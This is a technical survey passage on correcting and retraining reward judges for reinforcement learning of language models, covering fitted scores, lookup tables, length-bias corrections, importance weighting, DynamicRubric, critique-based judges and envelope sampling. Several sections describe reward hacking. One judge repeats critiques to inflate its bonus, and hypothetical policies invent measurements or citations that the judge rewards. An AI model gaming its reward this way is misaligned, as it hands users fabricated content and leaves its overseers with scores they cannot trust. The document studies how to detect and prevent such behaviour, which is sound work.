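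This second fit drops goal infeasibility and goal ambiguity because GRPO compares eight attempts at the same goal. Both are properties of the goal, so they are the same for all eight attempts and can't show which is better. Similarly, *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that when a reward combines a judge's score with the success of a plan's execution, the judge's score adds nothing to the ranking if it is constant within a group.

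Dropping the two dimensions probably has other benefits. The judge scores each attempt separately, so it might give the same goal 10 for ambiguity in one attempt and 30 in another, which would add noise to the advantages. Also, because each application has only 12 to 24 training tasks, the regressor could learn to use the goal-level scores to recognise tasks that the untrained policy usually failed, and rely less on evidence from the attempt itself.

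### Policies trained on the fitted score

The researchers compared the two fits by training UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an agent with 7 billion parameters, to use the presentation program Impress. They used the environment's rules to measure success in every run.

| Reward | Training tasks | Test tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | 43.0% | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, offline fit | 30.2% | 36.5% |
| SeekJudge, fit for reinforcement learning | 30.1% | 38.8% |
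| SeekJudge without step scores | 24.3% | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge, success or failure only | 21.1% | 35.9% |

The policy trained on the rules did best on the training tasks and worst on the test tasks. The policy trained on SeekJudge therefore scored higher on the test tasks even when the rules judged them, although SeekJudge's regressor had learned from only about 1,000 of the rules' verdicts. Training on SeekJudge also worked better than training on the rules when SeekJudge returned only success or failure, so a finer-grained reward can't be the whole explanation. The rules are sometimes wrong. On 71 OmniGUIRewardBench attempts where the rules and a strong model disagreed, a person who didn't know which verdict was which agreed with the model 48 times.

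Test success varies between repeated runs with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8. The offline fit beat the rules by 6.1 points, about twice that. The second fit beat the offline fit by only 2.3 points, so there is little evidence that the policy's own attempts made better training data for the regressor, or that dropping the two dimensions helped.

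This was also SeekJudge's best result. Across six combinations of policy and application, it beat the rules by an average of 3.3 points (standard error 1.15), but it trailed them by 2.5 points in one. No run used an unfitted score, such as completion progress alone or a plain average of the dimensions, so the regressor's contribution is unknown. The step scores, which the researchers set by hand, range from −0.15 for a wrong action to 0.15 for completing a sub-goal, and they added 5.2 points.

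The frozen correction also lost some accuracy as the policy changed. In runs with another policy, Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of attempts that SeekJudge passed rose by 13.7 points over 75 steps, while the share that the rules passed rose by 9.5, so the gap between them grew from 8.2 to 12.4 points. Two judges with no fitted correction had different results. The gap grew by 25 points for CUAJudge but by only 2.9 points for OS-Themis.

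### Using the fit on other benchmarks

The researchers fitted the regressor on one benchmark at a time and tested it on all three, to check whether it had only learned the benchmarks it was fitted on. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of passed attempts that were successes) and recall (the share of successes that passed).

| Tested on | Fitted on all three | Fitted on AgentRewardBench | Fitted on CUAStepBench | Fitted on OmniGUIRewardBench |
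| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentRewardBench | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.8 | 75.7 |
| CUAStepBench | 74.2 | 70.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| OmniGUIRewardBench | 85.1 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 85.3 |

Fitting the regressor to the 278 human verdicts in CUAStepBench was enough to match the joint fit on the other two benchmarks. The largest loss from changing benchmarks was 4.1 points. Each dimension has a fixed meaning and a known direction, so the regressor has less to learn from the labels.

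The offline fit worked less well when the researchers applied it to scores from another judge, an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B running in the same framework. On AgentRewardBench, the combination passed 90.1% of the successful attempts, but more than half of the attempts it passed were failures. A weaker model would make more mistakes anyway, but passing so many failures while missing so few successes suggests that its scores run higher than those the regressor was trained on.

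Both tests concern verdicts on separate tasks, so they don't measure how well the regressor ranks several attempts at the same task, which GRPO requires.

### A lookup table for types of subgoal

*SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) uses a category as the extra input. It trains small models on maths problems and on tasks that require software tools. A helper model splits each attempt into subgoals, such as drawing a conclusion from a set of bounds, and assigns each subgoal to a category. There are 424 categories for maths and 503 for tool use. GPT-5-mini then scores each subgoal from 0 to 3, using a rubric for its category.

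Jiang and Ferraro correct these scores with a lookup table. For each type and raw score, they estimate how often an attempt with that score completes the whole task. The table raises a 2 if subgoals scored 2 lead to success about as often as those scored 3, and it lowers any score that overestimates success. The trusted labels are therefore the outcomes of whole tasks, not expert scores for the subgoals.

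The next table uses invented counts to show how this could work for one type. The corrected score is the success rate.

| Raw score | Attempts | Successes | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 50 | 15 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 120 | 84 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 200 | 144 | 0.72 |

Suppose a GRPO group has four attempts, each with one subgoal of this type, and their raw scores are 1, 2, 3 and 3. The advantages are −1.51, −0.30, 0.90 and 0.90 before the correction, and −1.73, 0.50, 0.61 and 0.61 after it. The correction preserves the order but moves the second attempt from below the group's average to above it, so training now makes that attempt more likely instead of less. An increasing map of a single score can therefore reverse the direction of an update for one output, provided that the map is curved and the group contains at least three distinct scores.

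### Cells with few examples

Suppose another type has ten subgoals with a raw score of 2, seven of them in successful attempts, and four with a raw score of 3, two of them in successful attempts. The success rates are 0.70 and 0.50, so the higher raw score gets the lower corrected score. This can easily happen by chance. If the true success rate for a raw score of 3 is 0.72, four attempts will include two or fewer successes 31% of the time. All four will succeed 27% of the time, which gives a corrected score of 1.00.

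Jiang and Ferraro say their table preserves the order of the raw scores, which rules out the reversal but doesn't remove the noise. One remedy for the noise is to pull the estimate for a small cell toward the success rate for the same raw score across all types.

With 927 types and four scores, the table has 3,708 cells. Putting 50 examples in each would take at least 185,400 scored subgoals. That is feasible with an answer key, since the maths training alone samples eight attempts at each of 10,000 problems, but it would be very expensive if an expert had to judge every outcome. Jiang and Ferraro also regroup the subgoals every 1,000 training steps, and new types start with few examples.

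To check the scores, they sampled 100 subgoals across all score levels and judged by hand whether each reward was reasonable. They found no systematic disagreement but did not report an agreement rate. The sample can cover at most 100 of the 927 types, so it provides little evidence about individual cells.

The trained 4-billion-parameter policy solved 63.3% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 51.7% for a policy whose judge scored individual steps without types or rubrics. That comparison changes the types, the rubrics and the lookup table together, and no run leaves out only the table.

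### When the order changes

The lookup table preserves the order of scores within a type, but it can still change the order of whole attempts, because Jiang and Ferraro average the corrected scores over an attempt's subgoals. Suppose one attempt has raw scores of 3, 3 and 1, and another has 2, 2 and 2, all for the type in the example. The first attempt has the higher raw average (2.33 against 2.00), but the second has the higher corrected average (0.70 against 0.58). An increasing map is guaranteed to preserve the order of attempts only if it is applied to the final number that GRPO compares.

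The type of subgoal can also change the order, sometimes for the wrong reason. A type that occurs mostly in hard problems will have low success rates at every raw score. The table could therefore penalise an attempt just for including that type, even though all the attempts in a GRPO group address the same problem and its difficulty shouldn't affect their order. A developer could reduce this error by estimating the success rates from differences between attempts at the same problem.

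### Removing a length bias without labels

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, use length as the extra input and need no trusted labels. They assume that the judge's reward has two parts:

r(x) = r*(x) + b(c(x))

Here x is a prompt with its response, r* is the reward without the bias, c is a measurable characteristic such as length, and b is a bias that depends only on that characteristic. The method estimates b by fitting a smooth curve of reward against length across many scored responses, then subtracts the curve's value at each response's length from that response's reward.

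A correction that uses length as well as the judge's score can reverse the judge's ranking. If responses of about 500 characters get an average reward of 1.0 and responses of about 1,500 characters get 1.8, subtracting those averages lowers a short response's reward from 1.3 to 0.3 and a long one's from 1.9 to 0.1, so the short response now ranks higher.

The method raised the average RewardBench score of 33 reward models by 2.9 points. The researchers also used it to train policies to prefer the response the judge scored highest out of five over the one it scored lowest. With one reward model, the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama policy rose from 41.8% to 51.4%, and its average response shrank from 2,404 to 1,867 characters. Deducting 0.001 from the score for each character instead gave a win rate of 50.0%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the fitted curve.

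### What a fit without labels cannot detect

The method assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length on average, and it can't test that assumption. Huang and colleagues give the example of prompts that all ask for concise answers. Shorter responses really are better for those prompts, and the correction would remove that difference along with the bias. They therefore add a multiplier that controls how much of the curve to subtract. On RewardBench the best value was 1.4, because the shorter response is the right one in 60% of the pairs, but finding that value required the benchmark's labels. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer detailed answers, so other tasks may need a smaller correction.

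The method also can't detect a bias that nobody has thought to measure, such as a preference for flattery. It can't show whether the responses are good overall either, because subtracting the curve brings the average reward at each length to about zero whether the responses are excellent or poor.

Another problem is that the curve pools responses to different prompts. A request for an essay gets longer responses than a request for a date, so the curve mixes differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) measured the correlation between reward and length for five reward models, both across all prompts and within prompts. The correction cut the average strength of the correlation across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116 on one set of prompts and from 0.076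 to 0.096 on another. *One Bias After Another* (2026) likewise concludes that a global correction can miss or overcorrect the length dependence within prompts, which is the only kind that affects GRPO.

Trusted labels can separate a length bias from a real link between length and quality. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) did this for a judge that favoured short answers. Its correction fits the effect of length separately for correct and incorrect answers. A policy trained on the raw score shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps, and its validation score fell by 17 points.

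Suppose the judge gives correct answers 0.9 if they are short and 0.7 if they are long, and gives wrong answers 0.5 if short and 0.3 if long. If 80% of the short answers are correct but only 40% of the long ones, the average score is 0.82 for short answers and 0.46 for long ones. A fit without labels would treat the whole gap of 0.36 as bias. Among correct answers alone, or wrong answers alone, the gap is only 0.20. The other 0.16 arises because short answers are more often correct.

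Even a correction that uses labels may leave the score partly dependent on response length. When the reward was a continuous score, the policy's responses drifted longer or shorter, depending on which still raised the score.

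## Judges retrained alongside the policy

Agnihotri and Kapoor's frozen correction kept working for 100 steps on maths problems, but in a longer run the policy can produce outputs unlike any the judge was trained on. Developers can then retrain the judge during the run. The most direct way is to buy trusted labels for the policy's latest outputs. Cheaper methods reweight old labels or use old trusted data to grade new outputs.

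### Why more early labels don't help

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) traces the problem to judges that are too simple to represent people's preferences exactly. Such a judge can only approximate those preferences, and the best approximation depends on which outputs it is trained on.

Suppose quality depends only on length, and answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words deserve 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5 points. The judge can only fit a straight line. Early in training, the policy writes 100 to 300 words, and the best-fitting line rises by 2 points per hundred words. This judge ranks the early answers correctly, so the policy learns to write more. Once answers run from 300 to 500 words, the best-fitting line falls by 2 points per hundred words, but a judge fitted to the early answers still rewards length and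 gives a 500-word answer 13.3 points instead of 5.

More labels for short answers would still produce the rising line. Ackermann and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited labels on the starting policy's outputs, the judge converges to the best fit for those outputs, which usually isn't the best fit for later ones. A more flexible judge could follow the curve, but with labels only up to 300 words, its scores for longer answers would be extrapolations.

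### New labels in every round

In each round of iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses, train a new reward model on them, and use it to train the policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with 1,000 instructions each. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences in place of people. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the judges trained on those preferences had 70 or 160 million.

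They compared training the new judge on labels from the latest round only, from all rounds together, and from a sample of all rounds that kept the dataset the same size. Using all the labels worked much better than the other two. The sample covers the same policies as the full set, so it probably did worse because it had fewer labels. Old comparisons were therefore still worth keeping after the policy changed.

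The judges became more robust from round to round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every option the researchers tried. The researchers also varied where the policy started each round. Restarting from the original policy was reliable but limited how far training could go. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, so improving the judge doesn't necessarily undo what the policy learned from earlier judges.

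### Giving old labels new weights

Ackermann and colleagues retrain the judge without buying labels or even sampling new outputs. Some of the starting policy's outputs are ones that the current policy might also write, and importance weighting makes those count for more. For a labelled pair of responses A and B, the weight is

w = (π(A) × π(B)) / (π0(A) × π0(B))

where π is the current policy's probability for a response and π0 is the starting policy's. The developer multiplies the pair's loss by w when refitting the judge.

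Suppose the starting policy gave A a probability of 0.02 and B 0.01, and the current policy gives them 0.06 and 0.02. A is now three times as likely and B twice as likely, so the pair gets a weight of 3 × 2 = 6. If B had instead become a tenth as likely, the weight would be 0.3.

The method works because the starting policy's probabilities cancel. A pair appears in the old data with probability π0(A) × π0(B), and multiplying that by w leaves π(A) × π(B), the probability that the current policy generates it. With enough data, the weighted average loss on old pairs equals the average loss on new pairs.

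Real responses have many tokens, so the weights can become extreme. If the current policy makes every token of a 50-token summary 5% more likely, the whole summary becomes 11.5 times as likely, and a pair of such summaries gets a weight of about 131. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the judge's error is proportional to the largest possible weight and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labeled pairs, so if that weight is ten times as large, the same guarantee requires a hundred times as many labels.

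### When old data no longer cover new outputs

The method also requires that the starting policy could have written anything the current policy writes. Language models meet this requirement in theory because they give every possible text some probability, but a finite dataset may still contain no useful examples.

Suppose the starting policy put a table in one summary out of 10,000, and the current policy always does. Of the 278,496 labelled pairs used in the experiments, about 56 would contain one summary with a table. The current policy would never write the other summary in those pairs, so their correct weight is zero. Only pairs with tables in both summaries could get a nonzero weight, and the expected number of those is 0.003, so there would almost certainly be no relevant labels to reweight.

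Ackermann and colleagues limit the weights in their language-model experiments by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 131 into 1.005. A pair's weight would halve only if the pair became about 10^301 times less likely. The researchers also limit large weights in a second way. The refitted judge therefore probably learned from nearly the same mix of pairs as the original judge.

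### Results of the reweighted judge

Skywork-Reward, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, labelled the 278,496 pairs and judged the final policies. The table shows how often it rated the policy's response higher than a reference response.

| Policy and task | Standard training | One refit | Two refits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
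| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, and the others come from single runs. The gains are large on summaries and small on chat.

However, the method also changes the KL penalty. After each refit, Ackermann and colleagues measure the penalty from the current policy instead of the starting one, which lets the policy move further. In a separate set of single runs, standard training reached 59.6% and the full method with two refits reached 71.7%. Moving the reference point while keeping the original judge reached 67.5%, so about two thirds of the gain did not require refitting the judge. Refitting the judge with equal weights would show how much of the remaining 4.2 points depends on the weighting.

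The clearest support for importance weighting comes from a toy problem in which the policy chooses a point on a plane and the judge is a network with four hidden units. The experiment used the exact weights. With the original judge, the true reward rose and then fell. With refitting of the judge, the policy came close to the optimum in three stages. The starting policy had spread its choices widely, so the old data still covered the points that later policies chose.

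### Criteria that separate the current outputs

DynamicRubric, a method from researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent's WeChat, samples new outputs from the policy but doesn't label them. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) observes that a policy's outputs become more alike in quality as the policy improves. A criterion such as "answers the question" may separate good outputs from bad ones at first, but later every output satisfies it.

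The judge has two parts. A generator reads the prompt and eight responses from the current policy, then writes yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5. A frozen verifier applies each criterion to each response. A response's score is the weighted share of criteria it satisfies. GRPO trains the generator and the policy in alternating stages.

One part of the generator's reward favours criteria that split the current responses. If a share v of the responses satisfies a criterion, that criterion scores v × (1 − v), and this part of the reward is the weighted average of the scores over all criteria. With eight responses, a criterion that four satisfy scores 0.25, one that seven satisfy scores about 0.11, and one that all eight satisfy scores 0.

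This reward needs no trusted labels, but it doesn't distinguish good from bad. If every yes became a no, v would become 1 − v and the product would stay the same. A response that had scored 0.8 would score 0.2, and GRPO would train the policy toward the worst responses. The reward also favours splits based on irrelevant features, such as whether a response contains a table.

### Ranked anchors supply the direction

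The other part of the reward comes from anchors, which here are lists of seven responses to the same prompt, ranked from best to worst. The verifier also scores the anchors with the new criteria, and the generator's reward is higher if the scores follow the ranking. The generator receives only the current policy's responses, so it can't tailor its criteria to the anchors.

If S(i) is the score of the response ranked i, each pair with i ranked above j contributes

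log σ(S(i) − S(j)) / ((j − i) × 2^(i − 1))

to the reward, where σ is the logistic function. The denominator gives more weight to pairs near the top of the list and to pairs with neighbouring ranks.

For a shorter list of three anchors with correctly ordered scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the anchor reward is −1.05. Flipping every verdict changes the scores to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and lowers the reward to −1.80. If all three scores are equal, the reward is −1.39. The anchor reward therefore penalises the reversal that the separation reward can't detect.

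The training data contain 24,000 of these lists, or 168,000 ranked responses, from the Nectar dataset. Nectar was built for work on learning from AI feedback, so the rankings probably come from a model rather than people.

These anchors are rankings, not absolute scores. Like pairwise preferences, they don't set a zero point, so the generator's reward doesn't distinguish a list of seven poor responses from a list of seven excellent ones. A score of 0.7 also has no fixed meaning, because the criteria change with each set of responses. GRPO doesn't need scores to have a fixed meaning, because all eight responses it compares share the same criteria.

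### How much the anchors add

The researchers trained the generator with each part of the reward alone and with both. The table shows the average accuracy on six benchmarks of human or model preferences, with the untrained generator for comparison.

| Generator's reward | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 37.8% |
| Anchors only | 52.7% |
| Separation only | 56.9% |
| Both | 58.1% |

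Adding anchors to the separation reward gains only 1.2 points over separation alone, which is surprising because separation doesn't distinguish good responses from bad ones. Part of the reason is that the generator is instructed to produce criteria for which "yes" means the response is good, so the model's existing knowledge provides most of the information about which responses are better.

The accuracy measure also favours judges that give responses different scores, because it counts ties as errors. On JudgeBench, which compares two responses at a time, the untrained generator scored 36.4%, worse than random guessing. On AEOLLM, a test with longer lists, training raised accuracy from 17.8% to 51.2%, but a measure of the quality of the whole ranking rose only from 0.894 to 0.898. Much of the accuracy gain on AEOLLM probably came from breaking ties at the top of the ranking.

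The ablation tests judges on fixed benchmarks. Anchors could matter more in policy training, where the policy can learn to satisfy an irrelevant criterion. Comparing policies trained with and without anchors would test this.

### A stale judge against an updated one

To test whether the judge needs the current policy's outputs, the researchers first trained a generator on the original policy's responses and used it to train an improved policy. They then trained the generator again, either on the original policy's responses or on the improved policy's. The improved policy's responses produced larger gains, and more training on the original policy's responses sometimes made the generator worse. Both second rounds used the same kind of anchors, so the difference comes from the unlabelled responses.

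They also trained the improved policy further, with either the first generator or the updated one. The updated generator led to larger gains on all four writing and conversation benchmarks. This second comparison is harder to interpret because the updated generator had also received more training. Using the generator trained twice on old responses would separate out the effect of the extra training.

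The full method produced a much better policy than the alternatives tested. Each policy below starts from Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded the results.

| Reward in training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2.0 | WildBench | WritingBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 38.5 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 57.8 |
| Reward model, 70 billion parameters | 35.2 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.2 |
| Rubrics written from the prompt alone | 58.5 | 15.7 | 25.2 | 61.6 |
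| DynamicRubric | 67.1 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 64.3 |

DynamicRubric also came first when GPT-4.1 graded the same policies. Its lead over the prompt-only rubrics, which a 235-billion-parameter model wrote, reflects several differences, since the DynamicRubric generator is given the responses, trains on them and learns from anchors. DynamicRubric takes 3.0 times the computing time of training without a learned judge, while the prompt-only rubrics take 2.5 times, not counting the time needed to write them.

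### Human critiques that can grade new outputs

A written critique can help to grade outputs that didn't exist when its author wrote it, whereas a ranking applies only to the responses it ranks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques this way to train a judge that reads two responses, writes a critique and chooses the better response.

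Rewarding a model only for its choice gives a weak signal, since a guess is right half the time. Even strong models gave flawed critiques for 20% to 30% of their correct choices. Wang and colleagues therefore add a bonus if the model's critique makes the same main points as a human critique of the same pair. GPT-5-mini compares the two critiques. On 49 examples the researchers labelled by hand, it correctly identified whether the model's critique was sound 86% of the time.

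Human critiques were available for 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs, or 22%. For the others, a helper model called MetaRM predicts the reward. Each training step proceeds in this order:

1. The judge writes several critiques for every pair in the batch.
2. GPT-5-mini compares the critiques with the human ones, where those exist.
3. The helper model learns from these comparisons.
4. The updated helper scores the critiques for the remaining pairs.
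5. The judge learns from both sets of rewards.

The human critiques never change, but the helper learns from the judge's latest writing before it scores the rest. The bonus applies only when the choice is correct. If the reward is 1 for a correct choice and up to 1 more for the critique, a helper prediction of 1.6 gives a reward of 1.6 when the choice is right and 0 when it is wrong.

### Updating the helper or freezing it

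Wang and colleagues compared three versions in shorter runs, with human critiques for half of the pairs. The figures are average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Base model | No helper | Frozen helper | Updated helper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 53.5% | 54.9% | 55.5% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 61.7% | 62.7% | 63.6% |

Updating the helper added 0.6 points for Qwen and 0.8 for Llama, less than the gain from having a helper at all. For each base model, the updated version did better on five of the seven benchmarks. The helper's accuracy, which stayed high with updates and declined steadily without them, is more direct evidence of policy shift. Updating too aggressively, with a higher learning rate and two passes over each batch, was worse than not updating and lowered the Qwen judge to 54.1%.

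In the full runs, the critique reward improved the 7-billion-parameter judge on all seven benchmarks. The judge's listed scores average 63.4%, compared with 61.6% after the same training without the critique reward, a gain of about 1.9 points. The paper gives the judge's average as 64.8%, which doesn't match the listed scores and overstates the gain as 3.2 points.

The researchers then trained a policy against each of these two judges for 100 steps, and four language models compared the policies' answers. On average, they preferred the policy trained against the critique-trained judge 52.3% of the time and the other policy 39.4% of the time, and the rest were ties. The judges stayed fixed in these runs, so the policy result shows only that a better judge helped. The evidence for continual updating comes from training a judge.

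Fresh comparisons also didn't stop the judge from exploiting its reward. In longer runs, it repeated the same critique many times, which raised the bonus while its choices got worse. Updating the helper more often would have made it learn this mistake sooner. Wang and colleagues had to tell GPT-5-mini to check for repetition.

### One set of weights for two jobs

The methods so far use separate models for the policy and its judge. Training one model for both jobs takes fewer resources, and the policy's own graded outputs can serve as training data. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model this way. Unit tests supplied the reward. A second phase trained the same small set of weights to pick the better of two programs and to repair failing ones.

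The model improved on its training problems but not on new ones. After five rounds, it solved 77.1% of the problems in HumanEval, a separate coding test, while the untrained model and the model trained with ordinary GRPO each solved 79.6%. Its KL divergence from the untrained model was about 34 times that of the GRPO model.

The difference on HumanEval is about four problems out of 164, from one random seed. The second phase also weighted repair twenty times as heavily as comparison, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of learning to judge. It is still a reason to keep the judge's parameters separate from the policy's, because the reward came from tests and a bad judge can't have caused the drift.

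### New outputs or new anchors

The four ways of retraining a judge differ in what they refresh.

| Method | Trusted data | New in each round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iterated RLHF | 1,000 instructions with preferences per round, from a larger reward model | Outputs and labels |
| Off-policy correction | 278,496 preferences, from a larger reward model | Weights on old labels |
| DynamicRubric | 24,000 ranked lists | Outputs |
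| MetaRM | 36,255 human critiques | Outputs, graded against old critiques |

The best evidence for refreshing outputs alone comes from the DynamicRubric test that changed only the source of the responses. MetaRM also supports this, although its updated helper had more training than the frozen one. Both methods improved their judges without new trusted data, so a developer with a fixed set of anchors has good reason to keep applying them to current outputs.

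None of these comparisons shows what new anchors would add. Wolf and colleagues refresh outputs and labels together, and when they pool all rounds, each judge also has more labels than the last. DynamicRubric reports that WeChat's search service uses refreshed anchors to adjust the direction of the reward, but gives no figures for their effect. A direct test would update the judge on current outputs in every run and give each run the same number of anchors. Some runs would keep anchors from the start of training, and others would replace some of them with newly labelled outputs.

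New anchors should matter most when the policy starts doing something that no old anchor does. Suppose a policy begins to add citations, some invented, and no response in the ranked lists cites anything. The criterion "cites a source" splits the current outputs and so receives a high separation reward. No anchor meets this criterion, so it reduces all their scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. The ranking then can't show whether citations make an answer better or worse. Importance weighting also fails here, because no old pair compares two answers with citations. Human critiques of earlier pairs may not mention citations either. Someone has to label outputs that contain citations to correct the judge on this point.

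## Choosing which outputs to label

A developer who can pay for only a few labels has to find the outputs on which the judge is wrong. Developers usually label a random sample of the current policy's outputs. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a sample misses rare errors that training will make common. The paper proposes sampling instead from a distribution it calls the envelope, which gives extra weight to any output that some plausible trained policy would favour.

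Their procedure has three steps:

1. Draw a small number of outputs from a chosen distribution and obtain trusted scores for them.
2. Use those scores to correct the judge, for example by rewriting its rubric.
3. Train the policy on the corrected judge.

The developer buys all the labels before the final training run, whereas iterated RLHF buys new ones in every round.

### Rare errors that training makes common

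Suppose a policy drafts clinical notes and invents measurements in 1% of them. The judge scores these notes 0.6 higher than the others, although they are worse. A random sample of eight notes has a 92% chance of containing no invented measurements, so the labels would probably not reveal the problem.

As shown earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty with weight β multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/β) and renormalises. If β is 0.1, a score advantage of 0.6 multiplies an output's odds relative to the others by exp(6), or about 403, so training raises the share of notes with invented measurements from 1% to 80%.

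A judge can agree closely with experts on typical outputs and still be a bad reward. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes that a reward model's errors matter most among the outputs it scores highest, and notes that such outputs are hard to produce.

### A bound on the loss from a wrong judge

Let h be the true reward, r the corrected judge's reward, and ρ the distribution from which the developer draws outputs to label. Write π_h and π_r for the best policies under the two rewards. The regret is how much worse π_r does than π_h, measured by true reward minus the KL penalty. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

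regret ≤ (1 / 2β) × C × V

V is the recalibration error, the variance of h − r over outputs drawn from ρ. A corrected judge that scores every output one point too high has a V of zero, which is appropriate because a constant error doesn't change the best policy.

The coverage factor C is the largest ratio of a policy's probability for an output to ρ's probability for the same output. The comparison includes all outputs and every policy that is best for r, for h or for a weighted average of the two. In the example, notes with invented measurements make up 1% of a random sample but 80% of the trained policy's notes, so C is at least 80. If half of the labelled notes had invented measurements, the ratio for those notes would be 1.6.

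The proof starts from the fact that the regret equals β times the KL divergence between π_r and π_h. That divergence is a weighted sum of the variances of h − r under the policies between π_r and π_h. Each variance is at most C times V, because none of those policies produces any output more than C times as often as ρ does.

Both factors depend on which outputs the developer labels. The researchers focus on C because V shrinks as the number of labels grows, while C can be arbitrarily large no matter how many labels there are.

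### The envelope distribution

A developer can't compute C without knowing h. The researchers therefore assume a set F of rewards that contains both h and r, and look for the distribution with the smallest coverage factor in the worst case over F. For each output, take the highest probability that any policy trained on a reward in F would give it:

e(x) = max over f in F of π_f(x)

The values e(x) add up to more than 1, so dividing them by their sum Z gives the envelope distribution, ρ*(x) = e(x) / Z.

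Suppose there are three possible outputs, and F leads to three possible policies.

| | Output A | Output B | Output C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Policy 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Policy 3 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Highest probability | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Envelope | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

If the developer labels outputs from policy 1, the worst ratio is 0.50 / 0.02 = 25, for output C. Sampling all three outputs equally often lowers the worst ratio to 2.7. Under the envelope, the ratio for every output is exactly 2, the value of Z. No other distribution has a lower worst ratio, because raising one output's probability means lowering another's, and that output's ratio then exceeds 2. The researchers take this theorem from Shtarkov's 1987 work on data compression.

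The theorem shows how to minimise one factor in an upper bound on the regret, not the regret itself. A developer who spreads a fixed number of labels over more kinds of output may also correct the judge less accurately on each kind, which raises V.

### From the judge's own policy to the envelope

Dandapanthula and colleagues make the envelope computable by assuming that h and r are both close to the original judge j. Let π_j be the best policy under j. The set F contains every reward whose difference from j has a standard deviation of at most M over π_j's outputs and a range of at most S.

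The reward in F that most favours an output x raises the score of x alone. If π_j gives x the probability s, the largest permitted increase is

σ = the smaller of M / √(s(1 − s)) and S

This increase multiplies the odds of x by exp(σ/β), which gives the highest probability in closed form:

e(x) = s / (s + (1 − s) × exp(−σ/β))

If σ/β is 3, the odds rise by a factor of 20. An output with a probability of 0.60 under π_j can reach 0.97, an increase by a factor of 1.6, while one with a probability of 0.01 can reach 0.17, an increase by a factor of 17. The envelope is therefore π_j with extra weight on the outputs that π_j rarely produces.

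The developer can draw from the envelope by training a policy on the uncorrected judge, sampling from it, and keeping each output with probability exp(−S/β) × e(x) / s. If S/β is also 3, the developer keeps the common output 8% of the time and the rare one 84% of the time. This rejection sampling requires only the probability that π_j assigns to each output, which the developer can calculate from the model's token probabilities.

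This method requires an extra training run on a judge the developer already suspects, and it can waste many samples. In a simulation with five possible outputs, keeping one sample would take about 240,000 draws on average. The alternative is to add a bonus of β × log(e(x) / s) to the judge's score and train on the sum, which in theory produces the envelope directly. In tests on small problems where the exact answer could be calculated, only 81 of 486 runs using the Adam optimiser and sampled outputs came close to the envelope under the weakest KL penalty. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works for a language model.

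### Counting labels in a small model

In a simplified setting, the researchers can count how many labels each sampling method needs. One good output has a true reward of 0, and K bad outputs each have a true reward of −1. The judge gives the good output a score of 0 and each bad output a positive score. The starting policy produces a bad output with probability ε, divided equally among the K. Each label replaces the judge's score for one output with the true reward and leaves the other scores unchanged.

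Suppose K = 4 bad outputs equally share a total probability of ε = 0.01, the judge gives each a score of 6, and β = 0.5. If the developer labels three of them and misses the fourth, the fourth starts with a probability of 0.0025, and training multiplies its weight by exp(6/0.5), or about 163,000. It then makes up 99.8% of what the policy writes, so correcting the judge's scores for the other three achieves almost nothing.

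Finding all four bad outputs by sampling from the starting policy takes 833 draws on average: 100 for the first, another 133 for the second because only three unlabelled ones remain, then 200 for the third and 400 for the fourth. The envelope gives each of the five outputs a probability of about 0.2, so sampling from it finds all four in about 10 draws on average (1.25 + 1.67 + 2.5 + 5).

In general, the number of draws grows with K log K for the envelope and with (K log K) / ε for the starting policy. Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove that, when draws are independent, no distribution can improve on K log K by more than a constant factor.

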